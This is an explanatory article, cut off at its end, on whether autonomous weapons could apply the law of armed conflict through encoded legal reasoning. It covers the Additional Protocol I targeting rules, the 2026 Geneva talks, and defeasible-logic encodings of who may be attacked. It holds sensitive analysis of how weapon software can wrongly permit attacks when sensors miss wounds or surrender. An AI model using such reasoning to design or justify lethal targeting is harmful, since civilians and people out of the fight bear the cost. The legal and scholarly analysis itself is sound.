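# Computational legal reasoning and machine compliance with the law of armed conflict

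## The rules on attack and what machine compliance would mean

Computational legal reasoning is a field of artificial intelligence that develops programs to apply law to facts. It took shape in the 1980s around peacetime subjects such as citizenship, welfare benefits and trade secrets. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how wars may be fought. Both subjects bear on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. American warships have carried one such weapon since 1980, the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun with an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles. The use of newer autonomous weapons is harder to establish. Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though they have not been widely rolled out, according to ABC News'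 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Before an attack, the attacker has to make judgements under three rules. Distinction requires the attacker to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to verify targets, choose less harmful means, give warnings, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. When a weapon attacks without a person firing it, either the machine makes some part of these judgements or people have made them beforehand and limited the weapon's use tightly enough that the judgements remain correct.

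### The treaty rules

Most of the wording of the rules on attack comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives.

Article 50(1) defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few groups that the Conventions treat like them. Anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

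Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank meets the first part by its nature. A mountain pass may meet it by location, and a school by use if troops are sleeping there. "Purpose" means intended future use. The reference to circumstances at the time matters a good deal for machines because an object's status can change. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of this body of law, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying only civilians. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) points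 out that an autonomous weapon is much more likely to hit a protected object in a case like this than when it targets tanks, warships or military radars. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt whether a house, a school, a place of worship or another normally civilian object is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not.

The proportionality rule, in Article 51(5)(b), prohibits an attack if the attacker may expect incidental harm that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Incidental harm is death, injury or damage that an attack causes to civilians and civilian objects without being aimed at them. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the treaty does not specify how much harm a given advantage can justify.

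Article 57 turns all this into a procedure. Beyond a general duty of constant care to spare civilians, those who plan or decide upon an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, as a hospital would;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm;
- refrain from launching an attack that would break the proportionality rule;
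- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive;
- give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it;
- where several targets offer a similar military advantage, pick the one likely to endanger civilians least.

Britain and several other states read "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances, including military ones. An army with a hundred reconnaissance drones therefore has to do more to check its targets than an army with one.

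### Whom the rules bind

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye are not. States outside it are still bound by customary law, which consists of practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them. In a 2005 study of customary law, the ICRC concluded that distinction, the two-part definition of a military objective, proportionality and the main precautions bind every party to a conflict, in civil wars as well as wars between states. The United States disputed the study's method, though its own military manual contains versions of the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

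States agree less about the presumptions that apply in cases of doubt. The 2015 American manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. Its 2023 revision instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates otherwise. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that Article 50(1) applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment, and that the article does not override a commander's duty to keep troops safe. A human officer can work with that vagueness, but a programmer who has to set a threshold for doubt would be choosing between these national positions, probably without noticing.

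Türkiye went further in September 2026, at the close of the Geneva talks described below. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, its delegate accepted a text that repeatedly uses the word "must" only as a reflection of each state's existing obligations, and declined to acknowledge that the formulations are settled customary law.

### The reasonable commander

An attacker's judgement is measured against that of a "reasonable commander", a phrase that comes from courts and military lawyers, not the Protocol. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for, among other things, laying waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark during a retreat. He had feared a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges acquitted him on that charge because the situation as it appeared to him at the time could honestly have led him to his decision.

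Later bodies asked that the attacker's judgment be reasonable as well as honest. One was a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. It proposed judging proportionality by the values of a "reasonable military commander", but admitted that commanders with different training and combat experience might disagree in close cases. In the 2003 trial of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the tribunal's judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected.

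This standard applies to what the attacker could reasonably have known when deciding to attack. If a commander strikes an ammunition store after twelve hours of surveillance has shown only soldiers, the attack may well have been lawful even if a family hiding in the cellar dies. An attack by a commander who never looked may have been unlawful even if it harmed no civilians. The number of civilians killed therefore cannot by itself establish whether an attacker, or a machine, acted within the law.

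Machines also make the phrase "available information" harder to apply. A drone's processor might detect a child in a doorway two seconds before impact while no person sees the image. If that counts as information available to the attacker, the attacker had a duty to call off the strike. Otherwise, the army has a badly designed weapon but may not have committed a violation during the attack itself. The old cases do not address this question because in all of them humans both knew the facts and made the decision.

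### Three meanings of compliance

The legal duties fall on states and people. Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide upon attacks, states are responsible for the acts of their armed forces, and courts can try commanders but not drones. "The weapon complies with the law" is therefore shorthand, which people use for three different claims.

Sometimes they mean that the machine's outputs match the law, so it attacks only where a reasonable commander with the same information could lawfully have attacked. This claim doesn't depend on what happens inside the machine. A Phalanx gun has no concept of a civilian, yet its outputs over open sea are nearly always lawful, largely because very little besides a missile flies fast and low straight at a warship there. In the much busier skies over Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18.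 Testing outputs properly requires a set of realistic cases. UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, lists a field manual from the UN's disarmament research institute with scenarios on land, at sea and in the air and questions to guide states' legal analysis. A test for machines would also need agreed answers, and reasonable commanders may disagree in close cases.

A much stronger claim is that the machine itself carries out the legal tests. It would have some internal representation of "civilian", "military objective" and "excessive", establish the facts that bear on each, and derive a conclusion. Such a machine can still produce unlawful outputs, because it can reason correctly from wrong facts. For example, if its camera software mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle, the machine could kill the farmer even though its legal reasoning was flawless.

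The remaining claim is that people use the machine lawfully. A loitering munition like the Israeli Harpy circles over an area and dives on radar emitters. A commander who sends it over empty desert for twenty minutes, knowing that the only radars there belong to enemy air defences, has made most of the legal judgments before launch, and the munition does not have to apply any legal rules itself.

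In a paper on target selection, Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target legally, and singling out the particular target. Sari argues that nobody can fully discharge this duty at the moment of activation, because it attaches to the actual person or object that the weapon engages. Some of the duty therefore remains after launch, and the machine must carry it out if no person does. A defender of lawful use could reply that the treaty requires only feasible verification, and that good limits on time and place leave nothing worth checking. This reply is convincing for radars in a desert, but it weakens as more civilian vehicles are able to enter the area. In a town, the commander would be relying on the machine's outputs, even if official documents assigned responsibility to a human.

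### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a report containing "elements of an instrument". States agreed on these elements as components of a text but left its legal nature open.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reproduces the report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The ability to select is central to this description. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that selection separates these systems from software that only advises human targeters and from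 weapons that fly to a target a person has already chosen. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, made a finer distinction in the United Nations transcript from the end of the talks. He said a system counts as autonomous if personnel have named only a category of target and the system works out which objects within it to attack. A particular enemy formation that the personnel have identified themselves is instead a specific group of targets.

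It is less clear which components count as part of the weapon system. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft from that December, referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, while the adopted report refers to components "operating together". EJIL: Talk! warns that the adopted report's looser phrase, combined with a test based only on capability, could cover sensors and data links merely because they might supply data for a strike, and so subject them to the duty to review new weapons for legality.

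States argued over nearly every word about the human role. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), which urged them to keep or strengthen the draft, the paragraph on human control and judgement required a responsible chain of command to oversee the system so that a human could assess compliance with the law. It also restricted scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. The July version, by the ICRC's account, also prohibited using a system whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It called for testing in realistic and variable conditions, and for operation that is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

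Some of the draft was cut in the final week. On 3 September the chair removed a whole paragraph. In a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. The transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Austria's complaint, after the adoption, about important deletions and fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. In the same transcript, the chair says that the adopted text still requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise it. States read the requirement differently. Russia wants each state to decide the forms of control for itself. Türkiye stated for the record that the words create no new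 legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

The ICRC considers the text a sufficient start and wants two more rules in any treaty. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it fears their spread to police forces and armed groups. The other rule, which appeared in earlier drafts, would allow the remaining systems to target only objects that are military by nature, which excludes the bus. Both proposals reduce how much law a machine would have to apply correctly, because they rule out targets whose status changes with behaviour or use.

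The convention's Review Conference took up the report in November. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that the conference's committee chair had proposed a "draft protocol" by 2028. Seven countries had asked for one in 2027. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported for Reuters that about 100 countries backed legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference's decision of 21 November falls short of both proposals. It sends the matter back to government experts, who are to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and leaves undecided whether that instrument will be legally binding.

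### Three ways to build the machine

Under the rules agreed in Geneva, engineers are free to choose how a machine reaches its decisions. One option is a knowledge-based system, a program that reasons from rules, cases or values that people have written down explicitly. Its programmer might encode Article 52(2) as the rule that an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage. Each condition is a predicate, a statement that the program must find true or false of the case. Many legal rules are also defeasible, which means that their conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. For example, a soldier may attack an enemy soldier unless the enemy has surrendered. Lawyers can read such a program, follow its reasoning and correct it. The difficulty is in deciding whether the predicates are true.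 Even a perfect rule about surrender is useless until something establishes whether a man with one arm half raised is surrendering. Some terms also have open texture, which means that their meaning doesn't settle whether they apply to some new cases. "Excessive" is such a term, so a programmer who defines it precisely is making new law instead of encoding existing law.

A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data. An image classifier trained on many thousands of labelled pictures will give a new picture a score for "tank". A language model, trained on text, can take a description of a planned strike and the treaty articles and write a legal opinion. Learned models can handle pixels, radio signals and unstructured text, on which hand-written rules mostly fail. But they may do badly in conditions that were rare in their training data, such as a tank under snow and netting. A lawyer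 who inspects a learned model will find no line that defines a military objective, and the reasons a language model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer.

In a hybrid system, learned models supply facts or estimates and a knowledge-based part applies the legal tests. One model might give a probability of 0.94 that a vehicle is a rocket launcher, and another might estimate that three to eight people are in the house next to it. Written rules would then be applied to these estimates. Lawyers can inspect the rules, but the models' outputs do not match the legal tests neatly. If the 0.94 is well calibrated, about six in every hundred vehicles with that score are something else. Article 50(1) refers to doubt, and no treaty sets the probability at which doubt ends.

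## Rules with exceptions: how defeasible logic works

The written part of a knowledge-based or hybrid system needs a logic, a precise account of which conclusions follow from which facts and rules. Classical deduction, the logic of mathematical proof, handles exceptions badly, and the rules on attack consist largely of exceptions. Defeasible logic is one of the main alternatives that researchers in artificial intelligence and law have developed.

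### Why ordinary deduction fits law badly

In classical logic, if a conclusion follows from some premises, adding more premises cannot change that. In law, a new fact can overturn a conclusion. A lawyer who knows only that a person is standing in a field must treat that person as a civilian, but must stop doing so on learning that the person is a corporal in the enemy army.

If a programmer writes "every person is a civilian" and "no member of the armed forces is a civilian" as ordinary logical statements, they contradict each other once the data include a corporal, who is both a person and a member of the armed forces. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including that hospitals are lawful targets. The programmer can avoid the contradiction by changing the first rule to "every person who is not a member of the armed forces is a civilian", but must then rewrite every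 affected rule whenever a new exception is added. The program also can't apply the revised rule without proof that a person is not a member, so it reaches no conclusion about someone whose status is unknown, which is the case the presumption of civilian status is meant to cover.

Prakken and Sartor (2015) argue in *Law and Logic* that reaching a legal conclusion takes more than encoding the law and the facts and then applying deduction. Legislators can't foresee every case, so they write in general terms and add broad exceptions such as self-defence, which people then have to interpret. Bench-Capon, Prakken and Sartor point out in *Argumentation in legal reasoning* that clients come with a story rather than a tidy set of facts.

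Logic can handle exceptions, though it can't do much about interpretation. Prakken and Sartor illustrate two ways to do this with the rule that an offer and an acceptance create a binding contract, except if the person accepting was insane. A programmer can add the clause "unless an exception to this rule is provable" to the contract rule and state separately that insanity is such an exception. Or the programmer can write a competing rule that there is no binding contract if the person accepting was insane, and rank it above the contract rule.

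### The parts of a defeasible theory

Several logics in which new information can overturn a conclusion appeared around 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* lists one of them, Ray Reiter's default logic, whose rules permit a conclusion as long as it is consistent with everything else one knows. Checking that consistency can take a great deal of computation. The American logician Donald Nute developed defeasible logic later in the 1980s, and Guido Governatori, a computer scientist in Australia, has done much of the work of adapting it to law.

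*Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, by Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, sets out the standard version in full. This version was designed from the start to be easy to run on a computer, and one implementation can handle hundreds of thousands of rules. *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* shows that when the rules contain no variables, computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set.

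A defeasible theory contains five kinds of material:

- Facts are statements that the program treats as beyond dispute, such as "this person is a member of the armed forces".
- Strict rules, written with the arrow →, have no exceptions. "Sergeant → member of the armed forces" is true by definition.
- Defeasible rules are written with ⇒.
- Defeaters, written with ⇝, can block a conclusion but can never establish one.
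- The priority relation records which rule wins when two rules have opposite conclusions.

A small part of the law on attacking people can be written as seven defeasible rules. In these rules, "wounded" means someone who is too badly hurt to fight and has stopped fighting.

| Name | Rule | Ranks above |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | person ⇒ civilian | |
| Membership | member of the armed forces ⇒ not civilian | Presumption |
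| Immunity | civilian ⇒ attack not permitted | |
| Participation | taking a direct part in hostilities ⇒ attack permitted | Immunity |
| Fighter | not civilian ⇒ attack permitted | |
| Wound | wounded ⇒ attack not permitted | Participation, Fighter |
| Surrender | surrendering ⇒ attack not permitted | Participation, Fighter |

The set has no defeater, and adding one shows how easily an encoding can go wrong. A programmer might reason that carrying a rifle doesn't prove someone belongs to an army, since farmers and shepherds carry rifles too, but does cast doubt on civilian status. Defeaters express this kind of doubt, so the programmer writes "carries a rifle ⇝ not civilian". Now the program can't show whether a shepherd with a rifle is a civilian. To respect the Protocol's rule on doubt, the programmer would have to rank Presumption above the defeater, which would then have no effect.

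### Proving a conclusion

Antoniou and colleagues distinguish two strengths of proof. A conclusion is definitely provable, written +Δ, if it is a fact or follows from facts through strict rules alone. It is defeasibly provable, written +∂, if it still follows after the program has ruled out or overridden every argument against it. −Δ and −∂ mean that the program has shown that the corresponding proof does not exist.

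Anything definitely provable is also defeasibly provable. For any other conclusion, the program must establish all of the following:

1. Some strict or defeasible rule leads to the conclusion, and each condition of that rule is itself defeasibly provable.
2. The opposite conclusion is not definitely provable.
3. Every rule or defeater that leads to the opposite conclusion either has a condition that the program has shown to be unprovable, or loses to a higher-ranking rule for the conclusion whose own conditions are all provable.

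The rule that wins at step 3 can differ from the one that supported the conclusion at step 1. Antoniou and colleagues picture two teams of rules, one for the conclusion and one against it. A team wins if, for every applicable rule on the other side, it has some member that ranks higher.

A strict rule works like a defeasible one when its conditions are uncertain. If a radio intercept makes it merely likely that someone is a sergeant, the strict rule about sergeants gives a defeasible conclusion about membership, which a competing rule can still block.

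The program can also fail to return any answer. Suppose one intelligence report names a man as a member of an armed group because a second report does, and the second report relies on the first. The logic can't prove membership from this circle, and because it doesn't detect loops, it can't show that membership is unprovable either. The Membership rule therefore remains a possible objection at step 3, so the program never proves that the man is a civilian.

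### An unknown person, a fighter and a wounded fighter

Suppose a drone's camera picks up a stranger at the edge of a village, and the program's only fact is that the stranger is a person. The Presumption rule supports "civilian". The only opposing rule, Membership, does not apply because no fact states its condition and no rule leads to it. The program therefore derives "civilian", and the Immunity rule then supports "attack not permitted". The two rules that support the opposite conclusion both fail, Participation because there is no fact about hostilities and Fighter because "not civilian" cannot be proved. The program concludes that attack is not permitted.

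For a fighter, the facts include membership of the armed forces. The conditions of both Presumption and Membership hold, and Membership ranks higher, so the program derives "not civilian". The Fighter rule then supports "attack permitted". Immunity does not block this conclusion, because "civilian" can no longer be proved. Wound and Surrender could defeat the permission, but the facts trigger neither, so the program concludes that attack is permitted.

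For a wounded fighter, the program is given the additional fact "wounded". It derives "not civilian" as before, and the Fighter rule again supports permission to attack. But the Wound rule now applies too, and it ranks above Fighter. Since no rule in favour of attack ranks above Wound, the program concludes that attack is not permitted, although the fighter is still not a civilian.

A programmer can add rules to the set without rewriting it. Army medics belong to the armed forces, but the law protects them, so the programmer adds the rule "medic ⇒ attack not permitted" and ranks it above Fighter. Medics who join in an assault lose this protection, so the programmer ranks Participation above the medic rule. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) singles out this ability to stack exceptions on exceptions as natural in defeasible logic.

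### Arguments for and against

Formal argumentation reaches similar results by a different method, in which a program builds the arguments on each side and works out which of them survive. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, made acceptability the central notion and left out the arguments' content. A Dung framework consists only of a set of arguments and a record of which argument defeats which. An argument is acceptable relative to a set if, for every argument that defeats it, some member of the set defeats that argument. That member is said to defend the original argument.

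The most cautious way to evaluate a framework is to compute its grounded extension. The program accepts every argument that nothing defeats and rejects every argument that those defeat. It then accepts any argument whose defeaters have all been rejected, and repeats the process of rejecting and accepting until nothing changes.

For the fighter, one argument is "member of the armed forces, so not a civilian, so attack permitted". Another is "person, so civilian, so attack not permitted". Their conclusions conflict, and neither Fighter nor Immunity ranks above the other. But the shorter argument "member of the armed forces, so not a civilian" contradicts the second argument's middle step, "civilian", and Membership ranks above Presumption. Nothing defeats this shorter argument, so the program accepts it, rejects the argument for immunity, and then accepts the argument for permission. For the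 wounded fighter, a further argument, "wounded, so attack not permitted", defeats the argument for permission, and no other argument defeats this one.

Prakken and Sartor published a system in 1997 that presents such proofs as dialogues. *Defeasible Logic Programming* describes a proof in this system as a tree in which each branch is a dialogue between a proponent and an opponent. A proponent who argued for attacking the wounded man would have no reply once the opponent mentioned the wound.

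ASPIC+, a framework that grew out of a European research project of 2004 to 2007, fills in the structure that Dung left out. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) describes three ways to attack an argument. Suppose the argument is that a man wears an enemy uniform and is therefore a member of the enemy's forces. An undermining attack disputes the premise, for example on the grounds that the camera mistook a hunter's jacket for a uniform. A rebutting attack supports the opposite conclusion, for example because the man's papers identify him as a farmer. An undercutting attack disputes the inference but not the premise, for example because the local market sells old uniforms to anyone. An undercutting attack always defeats its target, but the other two do so only if the target is not the stronger argument.

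The strength of an argument can be judged by its last rule (the last-link method) or by its weakest element (the weakest-link method). Modgil and Prakken use the example of a professor who snores in a university library. Snoring is misbehaviour, a library rule denies access to people who misbehave, and a weaker rule lets professors keep their access. Under the last-link method, the professor has to leave. Under the weakest-link method, the professor may stay, because the inference from snoring to misbehaviour is weaker than either rule. Modgil and Prakken report the view that the last-link method suits legal rules, and they suggest that the weakest-link method suits empirical generalisations, such as "Scots like whisky".

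An argument about a target contains both kinds of step. "He is lying still, so he is wounded, so attack is not permitted" begins with an empirical generalisation and ends with a rule of law. Under the last-link method, the prohibition prevails because Wound ranks above Fighter, even if lying still is poor evidence of a wound. Under the weakest-link method, that poor evidence can defeat the whole argument, so that the permission applies. The choice of method therefore determines whether weak evidence of a wound is enough to protect someone.

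The choice between variants of defeasible logic has similar consequences. Suppose one rule supports the conclusion that a fighter is wounded because he is lying still, another supports the conclusion that he is unhurt because he is gripping his weapon, and neither rule takes priority. Lam, Governatori and Riveret explain in *On ASPIC+ and Defeasible Logic* how the variants treat such a conflict. The standard variant, "ambiguity blocking", treats the disputed wound as unprovable, so it no longer counts against an attack, and the attack is permitted. In the "ambiguity propagating" variant, a rule with a disputed condition can still block an opposing conclusion, so the program can't prove that the attack is permitted or that it is prohibited.

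Lam and colleagues use the example of a criminal trial with conflicting evidence on whether the defendant was responsible. Ambiguity blocking leads to a finding of not guilty, which many people would consider the safe error. In targeting, ambiguity blocking resolves a disagreement between sensors in favour of attack, so a designer would want ambiguity propagation instead.

Lam and colleagues also proved that one form of ASPIC+, using the grounded extension and a last-link ordering, is equivalent to a propagating variant of defeasible logic. That variant lacks the team rule, so its results can differ from those of standard defeasible logic. In their example, a general and a bishop tell a crusader to kill an enemy, while a captain and a priest forbid it. Standard defeasible logic concludes that the crusader should kill, because the general outranks the captain and the bishop outranks the priest.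 ASPIC+ reaches no conclusion, because neither the general nor the bishop alone outranks both opponents. Later argumentation systems also rank arguments by the values they promote, which matters more for proportionality than for these rules.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

So far "attack permitted" has been a single label. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, gives it internal structure. In the standard system, which goes back to the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951, O stands for "it is obligatory that". A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so the ban on attacking civilians becomes O(not attack). Permission, written P, is the absence of a prohibition, so P(attack) means that O(not attack) is false. Whatever is obligatory is also permitted, but an obligation does not imply that anyone fulfils it.

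Prakken and Sartor discuss an objection to this definition of permission. An act is weakly permitted merely because no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted when a rule expressly permits it. In law, express permissions usually serve to defeat prohibitions, and Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, model some of them as exceptions to the opposite obligation. Participation works this way, since it permits attacks on a civilian who is fighting and so defeats the prohibition in Immunity.

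The shepherd with the rifle shows why the distinction matters for a weapon. With the defeater in place, the program can't derive that he is a civilian, so it can't derive the prohibition on attacking him. It can't derive an express permission either, because nothing proves that he is a fighter. A machine designed to require a strong permission would not fire. One designed to accept a weak permission could shoot him, because the program had derived no prohibition.

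Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret (2018), in *A Deontic Argumentation Framework based on Deontic Defeasible Logic*, put both kinds of permission into argument form. An argument can assume a weak permission without a rule to support it, but the program must then check other arguments before it accepts the assumption. In this system, a defeater can show that a duty does not hold, but it doesn't create a duty to do the opposite.

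### Duties that arise from a breach

Some duties apply only after someone has broken another duty. Logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations, and standard deontic logic can't represent them properly. The best-known example is the "gentle murderer", which has three statements: you must not kill; if you kill, you must kill gently; and you do kill. The statements make sense together in English, but they lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic. They imply a duty to kill gently, and since killing gently is a way of killing, they also imply a duty to kill, which contradicts the duty not to.

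One solution is to rank situations instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal. Not killing is best, killing gently is worse, and killing cruelly is worst. An obligation then holds relative to a condition and requires whatever is true in the best situations that meet that condition. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives a more ordinary example. A manager ought to review a budget. A manager who does not review it ought not to submit it, but still has a duty to review it.

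Prakken and Sartor note that legal scholars have paid little attention to these puzzles, since criminal codes punish cruel killing more severely rather than commanding killers to kill gently. However, the law of armed conflict does include duties that depend on a breach. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state that violates the rules must pay compensation if the case demands it.

Governatori and his co-authors represent such sequences with the operator ⊗, read as "failing that". A rule for the wounded could be written as wounded ⇒ O(do not attack ⊗ call off the attack ⊗ compensate). The duty to call off the attack applies once the facts show that an attack has begun, and the duty to compensate applies if the attack goes ahead anyway.

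Programmers must distinguish a breach of a duty from an exception to it. When a civilian picks up a machine gun and fights, Participation removes the prohibition, so a soldier who shoots the civilian breaches no duty. The prohibition stays in force when a machine fires on a wounded man, and someone may have to answer for the breach. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) warns that logical tools built for exceptions can interfere with the idea that a duty can be violated, and that lawyers don't want offenders to excuse a crime as an exceptional case. If a programmer treated firing on the wounded man as an exception, the weapon's log would record the attack as lawful.

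### The wound the sensor missed

Suppose the wounded fighter is lying behind a low wall. The drone's camera shows his uniform and rifle but not the wound in his leg. The fact "wounded" never enters the program, so the program has the same facts as it had about the healthy fighter. The derivation is therefore the same and ends with "attack permitted".

The rules are correct and each inference is valid. The problem arises when the program shows "wounded" to be unprovable. This means only that nothing in the data supports a wound, but the derivation then proceeds as if the man were known to be unhurt. This is the closed-world assumption, under which a program treats anything it can't establish as false. The assumption is reasonable for a railway timetable, because the timetable lists every train. It is not reasonable for a battlefield, because nobody has a complete list of the wounded while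 the fighting is still going on.

Prakken and Sartor trace the issue to the program that encoded the British Nationality Act in the 1980s. They explain that treating "not provable" as "false" is suitable where the law presumes that something is not the case until someone shows otherwise, as with many exceptional circumstances, but not where the law requires specific grounds for a negative fact. If a benefit depends on being unmarried, for example, the claimant may have to prove it.

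In the rule set on attack, the danger depends on which fact is missing. If the sensors miss that a soldier belongs to the armed forces, the program treats the soldier as a civilian and holds fire. It also holds fire if they miss that a civilian is taking part in the fighting. The attacker may lose an opportunity, or even lives if the soldier then shoots, but these errors don't lead to an unlawful attack. If the sensors miss a wound or a surrender, however, the program can attack unlawfully. The ambiguity-propagating variant doesn't help, because it responds to conflicting evidence and here there is no evidence of the wound or surrender.

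In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) measured how much wrong facts affect a machine controlled by defeasible deontic logic. In their simulation, a robot arm pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells. The rules barred the cube from the centre cell unless it had first checked in at a yellow cell and a sign had turned green. The robot did not know the cube's true position. A learned model predicted where each push would leave the cube, and the planner discarded pushes that the logic ruled out based on those predictions.

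The robot obeyed the law in 64.7% of 400 runs, 5.9 times as often as a version that ignored the rules. When the researchers gave the planner true positions from the simulator, obedience rose to 93%, so most of the failures came from wrong position data and not from the logic. A typical position error was small compared with a cell, but the worst 1% of errors exceeded a cell's width. The rules also contained a contrary-to-duty obligation to leave the centre cell after entering it. This duty came into force 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube had not been in the centre.

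Even "in the cell" had to be defined. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs for the ban on the centre cell alone, using different definitions of the phrase. The robot's obedience ranged from 65.5%, if no part of the cube could touch the cell at any moment, to 97.8%, if only the cube's centre counted and only when the cube was at rest.

The logic took about 17 milliseconds per decision, while the planner took 12.5 seconds for each push. The system logged every rule that applied and the facts behind it, so the researchers could tell errors of perception from errors of reasoning. Such a log would be valuable to anyone investigating a strike. But the researchers found the false facts by comparing the log with the simulator's record of what was true, and investigators of a real strike may have no such record. It is also much harder to establish whether a man behind a wall is too badly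 hurt to fight than to establish the position of the cube.

### Demanding proof that no exception applies

The direct remedy is to stop treating missing evidence of a wound as evidence that a person is not wounded. Lam and colleagues show how to write this closed-world assumption into defeasible logic as an explicit rule. For wounds, the rule would be "⇒ not wounded". It has no conditions, so it holds by default, but any evidence of a wound defeats it. A programmer can leave this rule out and make the permissions depend on positive proof. The Fighter rule then becomes "not civilian, not wounded and not surrendering ⇒ attack permitted", and the Participation rule gains the same conditions.

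With these changes, the program still derives that the man behind the wall is not a civilian, but it can't prove that he is unhurt, so it can't derive a permission to fire on him. It can't derive a prohibition either. The machine holds fire because its designer required a strong permission before it fires.

The program also becomes much less likely to permit an attack on a healthy fighter. It is unclear what a camera could record as proof that someone is not surrendering, unless the person is shooting or advancing with a weapon raised. A full rule set would also need proof that the person is not a medic, a chaplain, a prisoner or an airman parachuting from a stricken aircraft. If the sensors could settle each of these six questions in 80% of encounters with healthy enemy fighters, and the chances were independent, the program would permit attack in only about 26% of the encounters. If they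 settled each question half the time, the figure would be under 2%.

Classical deduction had the same difficulty with the stranger in the field. Defeasible logic lets a program reach conclusions without first excluding every exception, but with this remedy the program must again exclude them all before concluding that an attack is permitted.

Waldner and colleagues found caution less of a drawback. When they made the planner treat the cube as slightly larger than it was, obedience rose from 64.7% to as much as 88.7%, and the robot also completed its task more often. But in their grid, breaking the rule could turn the sign red and freeze the cube, so obeying the law helped the robot reach its goal. A weapon that holds fire whenever it can't rule out a wound gets no such benefit, and an army might well decide it isn't worth carrying.

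The remedy is also stricter than the law that applies to soldiers. Article 41 of the Protocol protects people whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. A soldier may shoot at an enemy soldier without proof that the enemy is unhurt, and may attack one who is asleep or retreating. People who want autonomous weapons to be more restrained than soldiers may welcome the stricter standard, but a commander who needs to stop a retreating unit from regrouping probably would not.

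A compromise is to allow the default only after a search: "examined closely, and no sign of a wound found ⇒ not wounded". A drone that has seen the fighter from only one side would then have to fly around the wall before it could derive a permission, and hold fire if it couldn't. This comes closer to meeting the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Programmers must still specify how close the examination must be, which depends on what the sensors can detect and how often they miss it. Even a careful examination might miss internal injuries in a man with no visible blood.

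## What encoded law has achieved outside war

Since the 1980s, programmers have encoded long sections of peacetime law, and governments rely on some of the resulting programs to calculate taxes and benefits. These projects show what encoded rules can do, and what still goes wrong, even when the facts are easy to establish.

### The British Nationality Act

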